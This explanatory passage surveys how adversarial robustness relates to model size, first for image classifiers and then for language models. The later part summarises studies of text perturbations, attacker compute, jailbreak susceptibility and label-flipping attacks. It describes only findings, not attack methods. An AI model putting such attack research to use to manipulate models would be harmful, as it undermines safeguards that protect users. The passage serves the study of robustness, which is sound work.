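The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues loses 20 points of accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, gives a reference accuracy of 99.44% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. The network's accuracy is about 6 points below that reference without an attack and 26 points below it with one. The robust models that *VanillaBench* compared at the same budget had lower accuracies under attack, between 27% and 64%.

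Part of the loss in standard accuracy could come from differences in architecture, so *VanillaBench* also compares robust and ordinary models of the same design. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than their ordinary counterparts. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the difference was 3.5 points. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been much slower.

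ImageNet tests commonly use a smaller max-norm budget of 4/255. At that budget, the network Rice and colleagues tested in 2020 lost about 26 points of accuracy under attack, even at its best point in training. That figure predates the larger robust networks now in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes two of them, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which were among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025. Their adversarial training ran for 300 passes through the data with strong augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Such networks differ from earlier ones in architecture and training as well as size, so their ranking does not measure the effect of parameter count alone.

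### Language models

Adversarial risk is harder to define for text than for images because there is no natural equivalent of a small change to every pixel. Adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it the same. An attacker may also write an entire request instead of altering an existing one, and someone then has to judge whether the reply counts as a failure. The apparent effect of model size depends on which changes are allowed and what counts as a failure. *FLUKE* (2025) tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on mathematical word problems. Its measure of fragility was 10%, 2% and 2% for spelling changes, and 22%, 17% and 18% for negation. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) keeps the text fixed but varies how it is split into tokens, the units that a model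 reads. On multilingual mathematics, the resulting loss of performance fell from 21% at 4 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion. The splits cannot change the correct answer, but they are chosen at random, so the results do not measure the worst case.

Without adversarial training aimed at the attack, size does not reliably protect language models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by how much computation an attacker needs, and finds that attacks on larger models need more computation but that robustness does not rise equally. It cites earlier work, including *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), showing that attacks improve predictably with more computation, while size alone does not consistently improve robustness. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which tests models that score the quality of answers, the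 version with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 or 8 billion. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) finds that larger models can be easier to manipulate with meaningful text, perhaps because they understand it better. However, when the attack consists of wrong labels on the examples in a prompt, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) finds across 21 models that tolerance tends to grow with capacity, provided that the model can learn from correct examples.

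*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that adversarial training made language models that find relevant documents more robust at every size tested. Their robustness then followed a scaling law in both model size and data, whereas the same kind of law fitted ordinarily trained models poorly. This regularity may not carry over to chatbots, because retrieval has a clearer measure of success than open conversation.
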